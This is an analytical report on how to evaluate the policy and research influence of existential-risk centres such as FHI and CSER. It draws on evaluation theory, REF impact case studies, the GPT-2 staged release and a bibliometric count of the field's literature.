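# Measuring the influence of think tanks and existential-risk research centres

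## What these centres do and what counts as influence

Some university institutes and think tanks specialise in studying how global disasters might happen and how governments, companies and scientists could make them less likely. They study two overlapping kinds of risk. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risk is the risk that a significant share of humanity dies, or that the world suffers a comparable loss of well-being, even if people could later recover.

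These organisations ("centres" for short) say that they change policy and research, and funders support them partly for that reason. The claim is hard to check. Scholars have studied think tanks in earnest since the 1980s, yet Pautz (2020), in *Think tanks and policy-making*, still finds their influence hard to pinpoint anywhere, partly because "influence" covers several different things and partly because of how governments make decisions.

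### The organisations and their money

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it ran until April 2024. Its first funding came from the technology writer James Martin, who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. Only a small part of the gift went to FHI, according to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI, describes its early years in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). For the first few years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director. An EU project on the ethics of human enhancement paid some of the bills and gave the staff protected room to work on the questions they cared about more. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and 5 books. A conference on global catastrophic risk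 followed in 2008.

The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge in 2012. It works on biological and environmental risks, artificial intelligence (AI), and how to manage extreme technological risk in general. It publishes papers and reports, and also puts much effort into meetings. According to CSER's *About us*, it has held more than thirty workshops for academics, officials and industry, on topics such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

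Specialist think tanks aim more directly at governments. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) traces its origins to Yale University in 2016 and is now a US non-profit that takes donations, with a British subsidiary and a permanent Washington office opened in the past year (GovAI 2026). Its researchers write on subjects from American jobs to cyberattacks on the power grid and send comments to federal agencies, and it runs fellowships for people starting out in AI policy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in London, advises the British government on extreme risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology belongs to Georgetown University in Washington but does the work of a think tank, so a centre's legal form is a poor guide to what it does. Pautz notes similar blurred cases elsewhere, and some scholars now define think tanks by their activities, regardless of legal form.

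RAND is older than any of these and far larger. It is an American non-profit that does most of its research for government departments, and it studies defence, health and education as well as AI and pandemics. RAND would count as a "contract research organisation" in a typology that Pautz takes from the political scientist Kent Weaver. Weaver's other two types are the "university without students", which stresses its neutrality, and the advocacy think tank, which openly pushes a point of view.

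Funding sources matter when assessing influence. When a government department commissions a study, some official is likely to read it because the department asked the question, whereas a centre that relies on donations has to find its own readers. Pautz adds that think tanks often depend on short projects and put much effort into raising the next grant, which gives them a reason to claim influence early, perhaps before they have any. Reputation matters too. Pautz cites experiments by Carey Doberstein in which policy staff rated think-tank work as substantially less credible, and more ideological, than academic work. University affiliation may therefore help a centre even when the research is the same.

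### Output, uptake and outcome

Evaluators distinguish an organisation's outputs from its outcomes. The glossary of the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* defines outputs as products and services, and outcomes as their short-term and medium-term effects, usually changes in how people or organisations behave. For research, it helps to add uptake as a step between the two. A centre's outputs include papers, briefings, workshops and trained fellows. Uptake is other people's use of them, as when a civil servant cites a paper or a legislator borrows a paragraph. Outcomes are the changes in policy, research or risk that follow.

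Suppose a centre publishes a proposal for licensing dangerous virus research. The proposal is an output. If a health ministry discusses it in a consultation paper, that is uptake. If the ministry then licenses laboratories, that is a policy outcome, and if accidents become rarer as well, that is a risk outcome. Each step can happen without the next. The ministry may cite the proposal in order to reject it, or pass the rule and never enforce it.

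Centres find the first step by far the easiest to report. A post by the Hewlett Foundation, which funds think tanks, describes a South Asian meeting where researchers confidently explained which problems they worked on and whom they were trying to reach. In the session on "measuring impact", they fell back on counts of papers, events and tweets. The foundation advises against starting from the paper, because a paper rarely leads directly to a policy change.

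Outcomes also differ in kind, and the evidence for one kind may be useless for another. The most concrete outcome is a text adopted in law. If a centre proposes a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of computing operations used to train an AI model, an assessor can compare the proposed figure with the one in the statute. A centre can also put an issue on the agenda, so that officials who ignored a danger start to spend time on it, though they may never act. Signé's *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) stresses that many issues reach a government's agenda and go no further, so a centre can succeed in setting the agenda without getting a policy adopted.

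A centre may also change how people think, for instance by persuading officials to treat pandemics as a matter of national security as well as health. It can extend this to researchers by building a field. For Sandberg, that means convincing other researchers that a topic deserves study and that progress is possible, then drawing up research agendas, founding organisations and steering money towards them. Finally, a centre can train people who go on to make decisions elsewhere, and their later work may owe a great deal to the centre even if they never mention it.

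### Weiss: direct use and slow enlightenment

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, argued from the 1970s onwards that studies seldom supply a missing piece of information that a government official needs to make a decision. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) sets out the four uses of research she distinguished. Instrumental use means applying findings directly to a particular decision. Conceptual use occurs when research changes how officials understand a problem or its possible solutions. Tactical use means citing research to support or attack a position. Imposed use occurs when a rule obliges officials to apply evidence.

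Direct use does occur, as when US census counts determine how many seats each state has in Congress, but the National Research Council treats such cases as exceptions. It reports that programmes whose federal money depended on demonstrated effectiveness, one kind of imposed use, received about $1.2 billion in the 2011 fiscal year, less than 0.2% of non-military discretionary spending.

Weiss thought that research mostly works by the conceptual route, which she called its enlightenment function. Ideas from many studies gradually reach officials and alter which options they consider. She later called this process "knowledge creep". Daviter (2015), *The political use of knowledge in the policy process*, quotes her guess that decision makers may need five or ten years, or longer, to respond to consistent evidence. Later research gives her some support. In the William T. Grant Foundation's *One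 more take on the conceptual use of research evidence*, researchers examined 6,684 instances in which members of Congress and their staff used research on childhood obesity between 2000 and 2014, and classed 68% as conceptual. That is one issue in one legislature, and the share could be quite different for a risk that has no annual statistics.

Enlightenment is hard to observe, even for the people who experience it. The National Research Council doubts that officials can sharply distinguish the ways in which they use knowledge, and nobody else has access to their thinking. An official may hold a view that began in a centre's seminar ten years earlier and sincerely regard it as common sense. The theory offers an assessor little help, since Weiss conceded that knowledge creep was largely a descriptive metaphor. A centre with no evidence of influence could easily claim that its ideas are still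 spreading. An idea can also spread without being a good one. Weiss warned that the result may resemble "endarkenment", because ideas get simplified and distorted as they spread.

Tactical use creates the opposite difficulty, because a think tank's work can be visible but have little influence. Pautz describes how the German government brought the Bertelsmann Foundation, a think tank, into its talks with unions and employers on labour market reform around 2000. The foundation's benchmarking presented the reforms as neutral fact, which weakened the unions' objections. Its work was prominent and useful to the government, but this does not show that the foundation gave the government the idea. Some scholars go further and argue that think tanks mainly reassure politicians who have already made up their minds.

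An assessor should still give tactical use some weight. The National Research Council observes that once one side argues from evidence, the other side finds evidence harder to ignore. Daviter adds that rival bodies use research to contest who should control an issue. Research can therefore change policy by changing who makes it. For example, research that presents AI as a security question can give defence officials a claim to control it.

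### Kingdon: problems, proposals and politics

Weiss explains why the effect of research may be slow. The political scientist John Kingdon, in a 1984 book on the US federal government, explained why policy can nevertheless change suddenly. He described three largely independent streams: problems, which compete for officials' attention; proposals, which specialists develop and revise; and politics, which includes elections, changes of minister, interest groups and the public mood. A subject gets onto the agenda when the streams meet in a short "policy window", which a disaster or a new government may open. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, define the "policy entrepreneurs" who help to join the streams as people who invest time, energy and resources in pursuit of change. They may be lobbyists working in public, for whom Signé reports the term "visible",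 or researchers whom few outsiders notice, for whom the term is "hidden".

The proposals need years of preparation. Kingdon compared them to molecules in a "policy primeval soup", in a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*. Specialists float ideas over lunch, in articles and at hearings, revise them after criticism and float them again. Most ideas fade, and the survivors often combine parts of several older ones. The window may be very brief. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) contrast this slow production of solutions with fast agenda-setting, and note that most windows for major change close before anyone can use them.

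In the virus-licensing example, the centre works on its proposal for eight years without result. Then a laboratory accident makes headlines, a new minister wants a bill within weeks, and an adviser finds an old draft that combines half of the centre's scheme with half of a rival's. The adviser can honestly say that the centre was decisive, because no other workable text was ready, and a journalist can just as honestly say that the accident was. An assessor who had looked a year earlier would have found no influence. Without the accident, the same work would have been just as good but produced nothing visible. A centre that depends on two-year grants may not even survive long enough for such an opportunity to arise.

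More people also get involved at the end of the process. Signé describes later versions of the theory that separate the window for getting an issue onto the agenda from the window for a decision. Coalition-builders and party bargaining dominate the decision window, so the people who drafted a proposal may be absent when others settle its final form.

Kingdon's account is popular but loosely specified. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 English-language journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they repeat the complaint that analysts use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. With hindsight, almost any reform seems to have had a policy window and a policy entrepreneur. Cairney and Zahariadis have proposed measurable signs for each of Kingdon's streams, such as sudden changes in social indicators. An assessor could at least use these to check whether the window was open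 before the centre claims to have used it.

### Counterfactual, attribution and contribution

A father writes to the town council to ask for a pedestrian crossing outside a school. Six months later the council builds one. A shopkeeper had collected signatures for the same crossing, and the council's road engineer had already planned it for the following year.

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the father had not written. Here the town would probably have got the same crossing a year later. Attribution is the claim that the letter caused the change, or a stated share of it, such as "the letter brought the crossing forward by a year". Contribution is the weaker claim that the letter was one of the causes that together produced the crossing. It could be true even if the signatures alone would have been enough to make the council act sooner.

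The definitions in the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) are similar. Attribution requires some account of how much of the effect is due to the intervention rather than to other influences, though the intervention need not be the sole cause. A related entry on "additionality" lists ways an intervention can make a difference: the result may be larger, better, quicker, in a different place, for different people, or may happen at all. A centre that speeds up a law or improves one clause has made a real difference, though a smaller one than "we got the law passed" implies.

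In medicine and development aid, evaluators often estimate the counterfactual by using a control group of people who did not receive the treatment. A parliament passes a particular law only once, and there is no otherwise identical parliament, unaware of the centre, to compare it with. For most policy claims, the assessor therefore has to reason about what would have happened without the centre and state how confident they are in that reasoning.

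### The order of the questions

An assessor can take the questions in the following order, from easiest to hardest. Enlightenment may leave no documents, so finding nothing at the second step weakens a claim of influence but does not refute it.

1. What does the centre say changed, who changed it, and when? British universities already write such claims down as impact case studies, short evidenced accounts of effects beyond academia that they submit to the national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework.
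2. What traces did the work leave in government documents, in other people's research, in careers or in officials' memories?
3. How did the decision come about, step by step, and does the evidence fit the centre's account better than the rival ones?
4. What would have happened without the centre, and how much later or worse would it have been?
5. Did the change last, did it reduce the risk, and was it worth what it cost?

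## Turning a centre's claims into statements that can be checked

Most think tanks say that they influence policy. On Think Tanks, an organisation that studies the sector, surveys them every year. In *The On Think Tanks State of the Sector Report 2024* (González Hernando, 2024), 77% of 297 think tanks reported an impact on policy in the previous five years. In *The On Think Tanks State of the Sector Report 2025* (Ulloa, Mendizabal and Terán, 2025), 70% of 333 think tanks in 102 countries said they had "directly contributed to a specific public policy" in the previous five years. The figure was 62% in high-income countries, where most existential-risk centres work.

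Respondents to the 2024 survey could claim influence without supporting the claim, because no follow-up question asked how they measured or proved it. On Think Tanks' *Think Tanks and Impact* (2025) calls this a lesson for the next edition, and questions how many of the 77% could show a direct link between their work and an official decision. The sample may also be skewed. The organisers of the 2025 survey wrote to more than 3,000 contacts and got 335 replies, about one in nine, and think tanks with a success to report may have been keener to answer. Weaker organisations may also drop out of the survey over the years, as Stewart Nixon of the think tank IDEAS Malaysia suggested at a meeting described in On Think Tanks' *2026 State of the Sector Report* (2026). The fall from 77% to 70% may therefore reflect only a change in who responded.

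Ulloa and colleagues tested which features of an organisation were associated with reporting a contribution. Staff size, turnover and spending on communications made no significant difference. Think tanks with a team for monitoring, evaluation and learning were about 2.5 times likelier to report one. Evaluation may make a think tank more influential, but the researchers also suggest that such teams are better at finding and reporting influence. If so, a funder who compares two centres by the number of successes they report is partly comparing how well their evaluation staff find and report them.

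Think tanks have little faith in their own measurements. Bressan and Hoxtell (2023), in *Whose Bright Idea Was That?*, interviewed staff at 16 of them, including the Brookings Institution and the International Crisis Group. They excluded think tanks with close links to universities, so their findings apply more directly to an independent body like the Centre for Long-Term Resilience than to CSER. None of the interviewees claimed to have a measurement system that was useful across the board. Most tracked inputs and outputs, such as publications and media appearances, but doubted that they could learn much about impact from these figures. Only one organisation had ever paid for an outside evaluation, and only once. One interviewee described researchers who claimed to have influenced a decision because they had been in the room with a policymaker at the time.

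Staff at one think tank that works on ending violent conflicts enter each publication or meeting in a database and rate its effect on a three-step scale. "Knowledge" means that a decision-maker learned something, "attitude" that they changed their mind, and "behaviour" that they acted. The staff are rating their own work, and the organisation admits that the ratings are subjective, but the practice is useful because staff have to specify what kind of effect they are claiming.

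### Five questions to ask of any claim

"Our research has shaped national policy on pandemics" is too vague for any evidence to refute. To make it checkable, the centre has to state who acted differently, what they did and when, which piece of the centre's work prompted the change, and what evidence shows the link. The imaginary centre that wants governments to license dangerous virus research might write: "In March the health ministry added licensing to its draft bill. The official who wrote the clause had read our October briefing, and her email and the two drafts show what she took from it." A sceptic can then ask for the email, compare the drafts, and perhaps find that licensing was already in the September version, before the briefing was written.

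The person who acted should come from outside the centre, because a centre can always change its own behaviour. The date rules out some claims, since an October briefing cannot have influenced a July decision. The evidence is the hardest part, because a centre can usually prove that it gave advice and that a policy followed, but both could be true even if nobody read the advice.

British universities' impact case studies are good material for practice because they are public and follow a fixed form. In each one, the university has about 750 words to describe the impact and may list up to ten sources. Three case studies concern existential risk, and all three went to the philosophy panel. Oxford submitted *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, about Bostrom, for the 2014 assessment. For the 2021 assessment, Oxford submitted *AI*, about FHI's work on artificial intelligence,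 and Cambridge submitted *Existential Risk*, about CSER.

The 2014 case study shows how little evidence can support a broad claim. Oxford claimed that Bostrom's work had had a large impact on policy. Its main support was a list of bodies that had asked for his advice, among them BAE Systems, the MacArthur Foundation and a forum of the US State Department, but it named no policy that any of them changed. The longest chain of events starts in 2009, when Bostrom was an adviser for a meeting on biomedical risk that the Royal Society held with the International Council of Life Sciences. The Society's account of the meeting later reached a US presidential commission on bioethics. Speakers at the commission's session mentioned Bostrom several times, and the closing remarks praised a day "rich in input", but Oxford cited no recommendation that resulted. Its one piece of written testimony came from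 a BBC education correspondent and concerned the readership of a news article.

### Sorting the claims

It helps to sort claims by how close they come to a change in policy or conduct. An invitation shows that someone wanted to hear from a researcher. A citation shows that someone used the work, though perhaps only in a footnote. A parliamentary committee's recommendation shows that politicians have endorsed an idea without yet having to act on it. Creating a new body or drafting a law takes more effort, and a centre's ultimate aim is to change what a government or company does. Claims also need to be sorted by whether they are supported by documents, by testimonials or by no evidence.

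| Kind of claim | What the university claims | Evidence it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Bostrom advised BAE Systems and the MacArthur Foundation (Oxford, 2014) | Nothing |
| Invitation | CSER researchers attended policy meetings at Ditchley Park and Wilton Park (Cambridge) | Document: web pages about the events |
| Citation | A House of Lords committee cited the report on malicious use of AI (Cambridge) | Document: the committee's report |
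| Recommendation | MPs called for a standing commission on AI after testimony from FHI (Oxford, 2021) | Document: the committee's report, with paragraph numbers |
| New body | Bostrom's work inspired a research centre in Cambridge (Oxford, 2014) | Nothing |
| New body | CSER created a parliamentary group for future generations (Cambridge) | Testimonial from the group's coordinator |
| Draft law | CSER's work led to a draft bill on future generations (Cambridge) | Testimonial from the peer behind the bill |
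| Changed policy | CSER influenced a European Commission white paper on AI (Cambridge) | Document: the advice that CSER sent in |
| Changed conduct | Amlin, an insurer, gave £900,000 for joint research after taking Bostrom's advice (Oxford, 2014) | Nothing |
| Changed conduct | OpenAI delayed publishing results, as CSER had recommended (Cambridge) | Testimonial from another organisation |

The documents mostly support the weaker claims. This is partly inevitable, because a change of mind doesn't leave a written record that can be checked, as a citation does. But some of the gaps were avoidable. Amlin's £900,000 is the most specific item in the 2014 case study, and a copy of the agreement would have been enough to verify it.

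A document may also prove something other than the claim it is meant to support. Cambridge claims "significant influence" on the Commission's white paper and offers as evidence a copy of CSER's own advice, which proves only that CSER produced the advice. To show influence, CSER would need a passage in the white paper that resembles its advice but not other organisations' submissions, or an official who remembers using the advice. Cambridge also states that CSER inspired the Finnish government to commission a report on existential risk, but its witness is a professor at Tampere University, not a Finnish official. The professor may well know what happened, but an assessor would want to ask how they know.

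It is also often hard to tell whether the centre or one of its members made the difference. The economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER, co-organised a workshop at the Vatican in May 2014 and afterwards urged the Pope to speak about climate change. He was a corresponding author of the Vatican report that followed in April 2015, and the Pope's encyclical on the environment came a month later. This chain of events is unusually complete, although the encyclical followed the report so soon that the workshop and the conversation with the Pope seem likelier to have influenced it. But Dasgupta had been a professor at Cambridge since 1992, twenty years before CSER existed, so the Vatican might easily have invited him without it.

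Oxford's remark that Bostrom inspired the Cambridge centre, CSER, is plausible too, since he served as an external adviser to it. Cambridge named Price, Rees and Tallinn when it described CSER's founding, but did not mention him. Both universities could be right, because someone can influence a centre's founders without helping to found it. Tallinn or Price could confirm whether Bostrom influenced them.

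### The parliamentary group and the draft bill

Cambridge describes the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations as one of the most tangible results of CSER's work. All-party groups are informal clubs of MPs and peers from several parties and have no power to make policy. Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student and CSER affiliate, co-wrote a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures* that recommended such a group. CSER researchers then set up the group with MPs and peers, and CSER ran its secretariat for the first year. The group's coordinator testified that it would not exist without CSER's research.

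That testimony is easy to believe, even from someone with a stake in the group, because CSER largely built it. For the same reason, the group's existence is closer to an output than to an outcome. Four CSER researchers spoke at its events on technological risk, and one of them wrote up the findings. Influence depends on what the politicians and officials then did. Cambridge gives less evidence of that: an inquiry into long-term thinking in policymaking, which the group launched with CSER in late 2019, advice to civil servants in one department, and some mentions in parliamentary debates. It names no decision that changed as a result. Members have to register such groups again after a general election, so Parliament's register should show whether this one still exists.

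The draft bill has a better witness in John Bird, a member of the House of Lords who became co-chair of the group in February 2019 and led a campaign for a law to protect future generations. According to Cambridge, he confirmed that without CSER's work the campaign would not have started and the draft bill would not exist. He was describing his own actions and had no obvious need to flatter a university. But he visited CSER on 1 March 2019 to discuss the launch of the campaign and the bill, so he must already have had both in mind. He may have got the idea earlier from the group or the *Futures* paper, or from Wales, which had passed its own Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015.

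Cambridge adds that the bill includes some of the paper's recommendations, without listing them. Anyone can check this by comparing the two texts, and the useful evidence would be recommendations that appear in the paper and the bill but not in the Welsh act. Bird introduced the bill in the House of Lords, and it had not become law when the 2021–22 session of Parliament ended. The evidence supports only the claim that CSER helped a peer to write a bill and probably encouraged him to try.

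### The committee recommendations

Oxford's 2021 case study links FHI testimony to recommendations by three groups of British politicians. The first was the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which heard from the FHI researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt during an inquiry into robotics and AI. The committee's October 2016 report did call for a standing commission on AI to identify principles for developing and using the technology, advise the government and encourage public discussion. The committee wanted the commission to be based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, as Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* records.

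Oxford gives paragraph numbers, so a reader can check whether the committee drew on Cotton-Barratt just before making its recommendation or quoted him on something else. Even a close match would show only that he contributed, because other witnesses may have asked for the same thing. Oxford dates his testimony to 24 March 2016, which needs correcting or explaining. According to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the inquiry had opened only two days earlier, and committees normally collect written evidence before they question witnesses.

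The government replied in January 2017. In a statement published by the British Academy (2017), the leaders of a joint Royal Society and British Academy project on data governance welcomed its "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and regulation. That was much vaguer than a new commission. By 2018, however, the government planned a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise ministers and regulators on the ethics of data and AI, as Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* describes. Its remit resembles what the MPs had wanted. Oxford could argue that the committee's idea led to the new centre, but the two academies were working on similar questions at the same time, and their project is an obvious rival explanation.

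The second group was the House of Lords committee on AI. Bostrom testified to it in October 2017, and FHI sent written evidence. Oxford connects this with two of the committee's recommendations. One asked for more funded PhD places in AI, which almost any university would have requested, so it is very weak evidence of FHI's influence. The other would have required applicants for AI research grants to show that they had considered how others might misuse their results. FHI may well have contributed to this one, because misuse was one of its specialities, few other witnesses would have put it first, and the committee also cited the malicious-use report that FHI and CSER had helped to write. The government responded in June 2018, according to the UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). But a response does not commit anyone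 to act, and Oxford offers no evidence that research funders changed their application forms.

The last is the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, another informal group. It quoted Allan Dafoe, who later led the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford, as saying that AI is both a national and an international issue, and then recommended more attention to developments abroad. Hardly anyone would dispute Dafoe's remark. The group held its session in October 2017, but Oxford's own staff list gives his start date as September 2018. He may have had a looser connection with FHI before then. GovAI traces its origins to Yale, so Yale might have as good a claim to the quotation as Oxford.

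### The malicious-use report and GPT-2

Both universities list *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) among their six pieces of underlying research. The paper, which has 26 authors, grew out of a workshop that FHI and CSER organised in 2017. It describes how criminals, states and propagandists might use AI, and suggests that researchers take more care over what they publish, in some cases by assessing the risks first. The rules allow each university to claim the work of its own staff, but anyone who adds up the two centres' achievements will count this paper twice.

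Cambridge makes the bolder claim that OpenAI, the AI company, had started to follow this recommendation and delayed publishing some results in early 2019. The results concerned GPT-2, a language model that could write unusually fluent text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the largest version for fear of misuse. It then released larger and larger versions, and the full model in November. This conduct is publicly documented, came after the report and resembles what the report proposed, but it is difficult to show that OpenAI acted because of the report.

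Cambridge's witness is a programme lead at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI companies and other organisations, not someone at OpenAI. A more serious problem is that two of the 26 authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI when the report came out, so OpenAI staff helped write the recommendation that OpenAI later followed. Perhaps the workshop and the writing persuaded them, and they persuaded their colleagues. Or perhaps they already held this view and put it into the report and later into the GPT-2 release. An assessor could try to find out which happened by asking whether anyone at OpenAI had proposed withholding a model before the 2017 workshop.

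Miles Brundage, the report's lead author, left Oxford in August 2018, according to Oxford's staff list, and joined OpenAI before the GPT-2 announcement. If the centres did change OpenAI's conduct, they may have done so more through him than through the report. Oxford also credits FHI researchers "led by Miles Brundage" with contributing to an OpenAI-led report on trustworthy AI in April 2020, but his Oxford job had ended twenty months earlier. Other FHI staff did contribute to that report. OpenAI then announced that it would adopt several of the recommendations, but this was a statement of intent by the company that had led the writing of them.

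The evidence supports this version of the GPT-2 claim: "In 2019 OpenAI released a language model in stages because it feared misuse, a year after researchers from FHI, CSER, OpenAI and elsewhere jointly called for more caution in publishing." This wording still reflects well on the centres, but it leaves out the claim that they caused the staged release.

### How the panels grade impact

The REF defines impact as an effect on, change or benefit to the economy, society, culture, public policy, health, the environment or quality of life, beyond academia. Panels of experts read the case studies and judge their reach (how many and how varied the people affected) and their significance (how much difference the research made to them). Grades run from four stars down to one, then "unclassified". Impact made up 25% of a department's overall result in 2021, and the funding bodies use the results to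 divide up research money, so universities have good reason to write their case studies persuasively.

The REF publishes the proportion of each department's impact work at each grade, but not the grade of any single case study. In philosophy, according to the REF's *Results and submissions*, Cambridge had 66.7% of its impact work at four stars, while Oxford had 43.8% at four stars and 12.5% unclassified. These figures do not show how CSER's or FHI's work was graded. The University of Cambridge's *Success in REF 2021* reports that four of Cambridge's six case studies got the top grade, but does not name them. Without further information, the chance that CSER's case study was among the four is two in three.

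Oxford's percentages are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which would fit eight case studies if the panel split at least one of them between two grades. The unclassified 12.5% would then equal one whole case study, but the published figures don't show which. A case study can be unclassified even if the research had an effect, because a panel must also give that grade to one that breaks the rules, for example because the underlying research was too weak. Cambridge evidently had this rule in mind when it assured the panel that its research met the "2* requirement". Anyone who cites the 12.5% against FHI or the 66.7% in favour of CSER is guessing.

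There is a reasonable case for letting experts judge written accounts instead of counting things. *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* (Stevenson, Grant and colleagues, 2023) found 79 topics of impact, 59 types of beneficiary and no single route from research to effect in the more than 6,000 case studies from 2021. It concluded that it would be hard to devise a balanced set of metrics for such variety. The average time from the start of the research to the end of the impact was about ten years, far longer than most grants last. A written account can also include the steps in between, which a count cannot. For example, a citation count would not have revealed the overlap between the malicious-use report's authors and OpenAI's staff.

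The weakness is that universities choose which stories to tell. They submit their best few, pick the witnesses and write the text, and the form has no section for projects that failed. After reading a sample, Stevenson and colleagues observe that British research has had a significant effect on society and the economy, but a collection of chosen successes could hardly suggest otherwise, and it cannot show how often such research succeeds. Universities also choose what to include within each case study. Cambridge describes the submissions it believes influenced the European Commission and has no reason to mention any that officials ignored.

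A funder can correct for this better than a REF panel can, because it can ask for more than the highlights. It could ask a centre to list every policy project it started in a given year and to answer the same five questions for each one, including projects where nobody has yet done anything differently as a result.

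## Measuring influence on research

Academics usually cite the work they use, so a centre's influence on research leaves more traces than its influence on ministers. An assessor can count papers, citations, authors, new institutes and grants, and can check whether AI laboratories have taken up a centre's ideas, though any of these measures can mislead.

The number of papers a centre publishes doesn't show how much others use its work. Citations are better evidence of that, but a citation count includes citations by critics and by people who have misunderstood the work. Sandberg complains of this with Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's famous estimate that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation, which came out of a programme connected with FHI. He also writes that a 2021 paper on government measures against COVID-19, which he lists among FHI's contributions, is one of the ten most widely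 referenced in the history of the journal *Science*. A three-year-old paper could hardly have reached the top ten for academic citations in a journal more than a century old, so he may mean mentions in the news and on social media.

A growing number of authors may mean that a topic has spread, or only that the centre's former staff now work elsewhere. A new institute may depend on the same donors as the centre. A grant shows that somebody persuaded a funder, who may know less about the subject than researchers do.

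Uptake by laboratories matters a great deal for AI risk but is hard to count. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong of FHI and a researcher at Google DeepMind published a paper on AI agents that people can safely interrupt. The University of Oxford cites a press release from FHI's own website, in which the DeepMind researcher calls the collaboration a pleasure and predicts more of it. This shows that the two worked together, but to show that DeepMind adopted the idea, Oxford would need to cite an AI system that the company had built or tested with it.

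### Counting papers by their shared references

Jehn, Engler and colleagues made the first systematic count of the field in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025). In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications, for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in the title, the abstract or, where available, the full text. They found 3,437 documents and sorted them by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same earlier works.

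Jehn and colleagues measured the link between two documents by fractional counting, which counts each shared reference as 1 divided by the number of documents in the collection that cite it. A rarely cited reference counts for more because it is better evidence that the two documents have a subject in common. Suppose a paper on engineered viruses and a paper on laboratory safety both cite Bostrom's 2002 article, which introduced the term "existential risk", and an obscure survey of laboratory accidents. If 100 documents in the collection cite Bostrom's article and only four cite the survey, the link between the two papers is 1/100 + 1/4 = 0.26. A paper on AI that shares only the Bostrom reference with the virus paper has a link of 0.01 to it. Fractional counting therefore makes the laboratory paper's link to the virus paper 26 times as strong as the AI paper's, whereas simply counting shared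 references would make it twice as strong.

A computer program then grouped closely linked documents into clusters. Roughly half of the 3,437 documents had little or no connection to the main group, in some cases because OpenAlex lacked their reference lists. The researchers set these aside, along with very small clusters and documents that shared only one reference with the rest. They then read titles and abstracts and voted to remove clusters on other subjects, such as illness. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: the field's founding texts, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism (the use of technology to go beyond human limits), food security and global resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnologies.

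The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, an average increase of roughly 23% a year. About a quarter of each year's documents concern AI. The annual total fell in 2020, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers dropped other work to help with COVID-19. If so, an assessor counting papers would have rated the field lower in a year when governments particularly needed it.

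The yearly totals still include some documents from outside the field, which use "existential risk" in its everyday sense of a threat to an industry or to one person's life, or mention it only in passing. Most papers in the pandemics cluster use the term loosely. In the climate cluster, only two documents discuss what an existential risk from climate change would be, and one of them includes threats to a single person's survival. The growth is probably still real, because an older bibliography, in which researchers tagged the relevant papers by hand, shows a similar trend. An assessor could repeat the search using only "global catastrophic risk", which has almost no other meaning.

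The search also misses relevant work. For example, Jehn's count excludes a study he co-wrote on seaweed as food after a nuclear war, because the study uses neither search term.

The measured size of the field depends heavily on which catalogue is searched. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, searched two commercial catalogues for publications up to 2024. Scopus had 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", while Web of Science had 244 and 76. Since some documents may use both terms, the Scopus searches found at most 586 different documents, about a sixth of what OpenAlex returned. The gap is probably largely because OpenAlex searches the full text of many documents and so finds passing mentions. When a centre reports how fast its field has grown, the assessor should ask which catalogue it used and what it searched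 for.

Jehn and colleagues work in the field they measured. They disclose that three of the nine authors are at CSER and two are at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that also funded FHI, paid for the research. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, who have published more in the field than anyone else, commented on drafts. The team needed expertise to decide which clusters were relevant, but their involvement in the field also gave them a reason to conclude that it is "firmly established". They published their data and code, so a sceptic can choose different clusters and check whether the result changes. They also reported several findings that reflect poorly on the field.

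### Has the work spread beyond its founders?

Authors in the United States and Britain account for around 60% of the publications. About three-quarters of all authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Many of the most prolific authors belong or belonged to ALLFED, CSER, FHI or the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. A small group wrote most of the papers in two clusters, the founding texts and food security.

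No small group dominates the other eight clusters, which suggests that the terms have reached people the founders did not hire. But Jehn and colleagues find that researchers in other fields often raise existential risk only as a discussion point, while working mainly on something else. A paper on hospital planning that mentions human extinction in its introduction is weak evidence that the centres changed how its author works.

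Research on nuclear war is an example of how little the field's ideas have spread. It began decades before anyone used the term "global catastrophic risk", and it has its own literature with close ties to climate science. It does not appear as a cluster, even though nuclear war is one of the clearest examples of a global catastrophic risk. Climate change does have a cluster, but it consists mostly of work on climate by people in the field, with less by climate scientists who have adopted the field's ideas. Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field is still partly isolated from other research.

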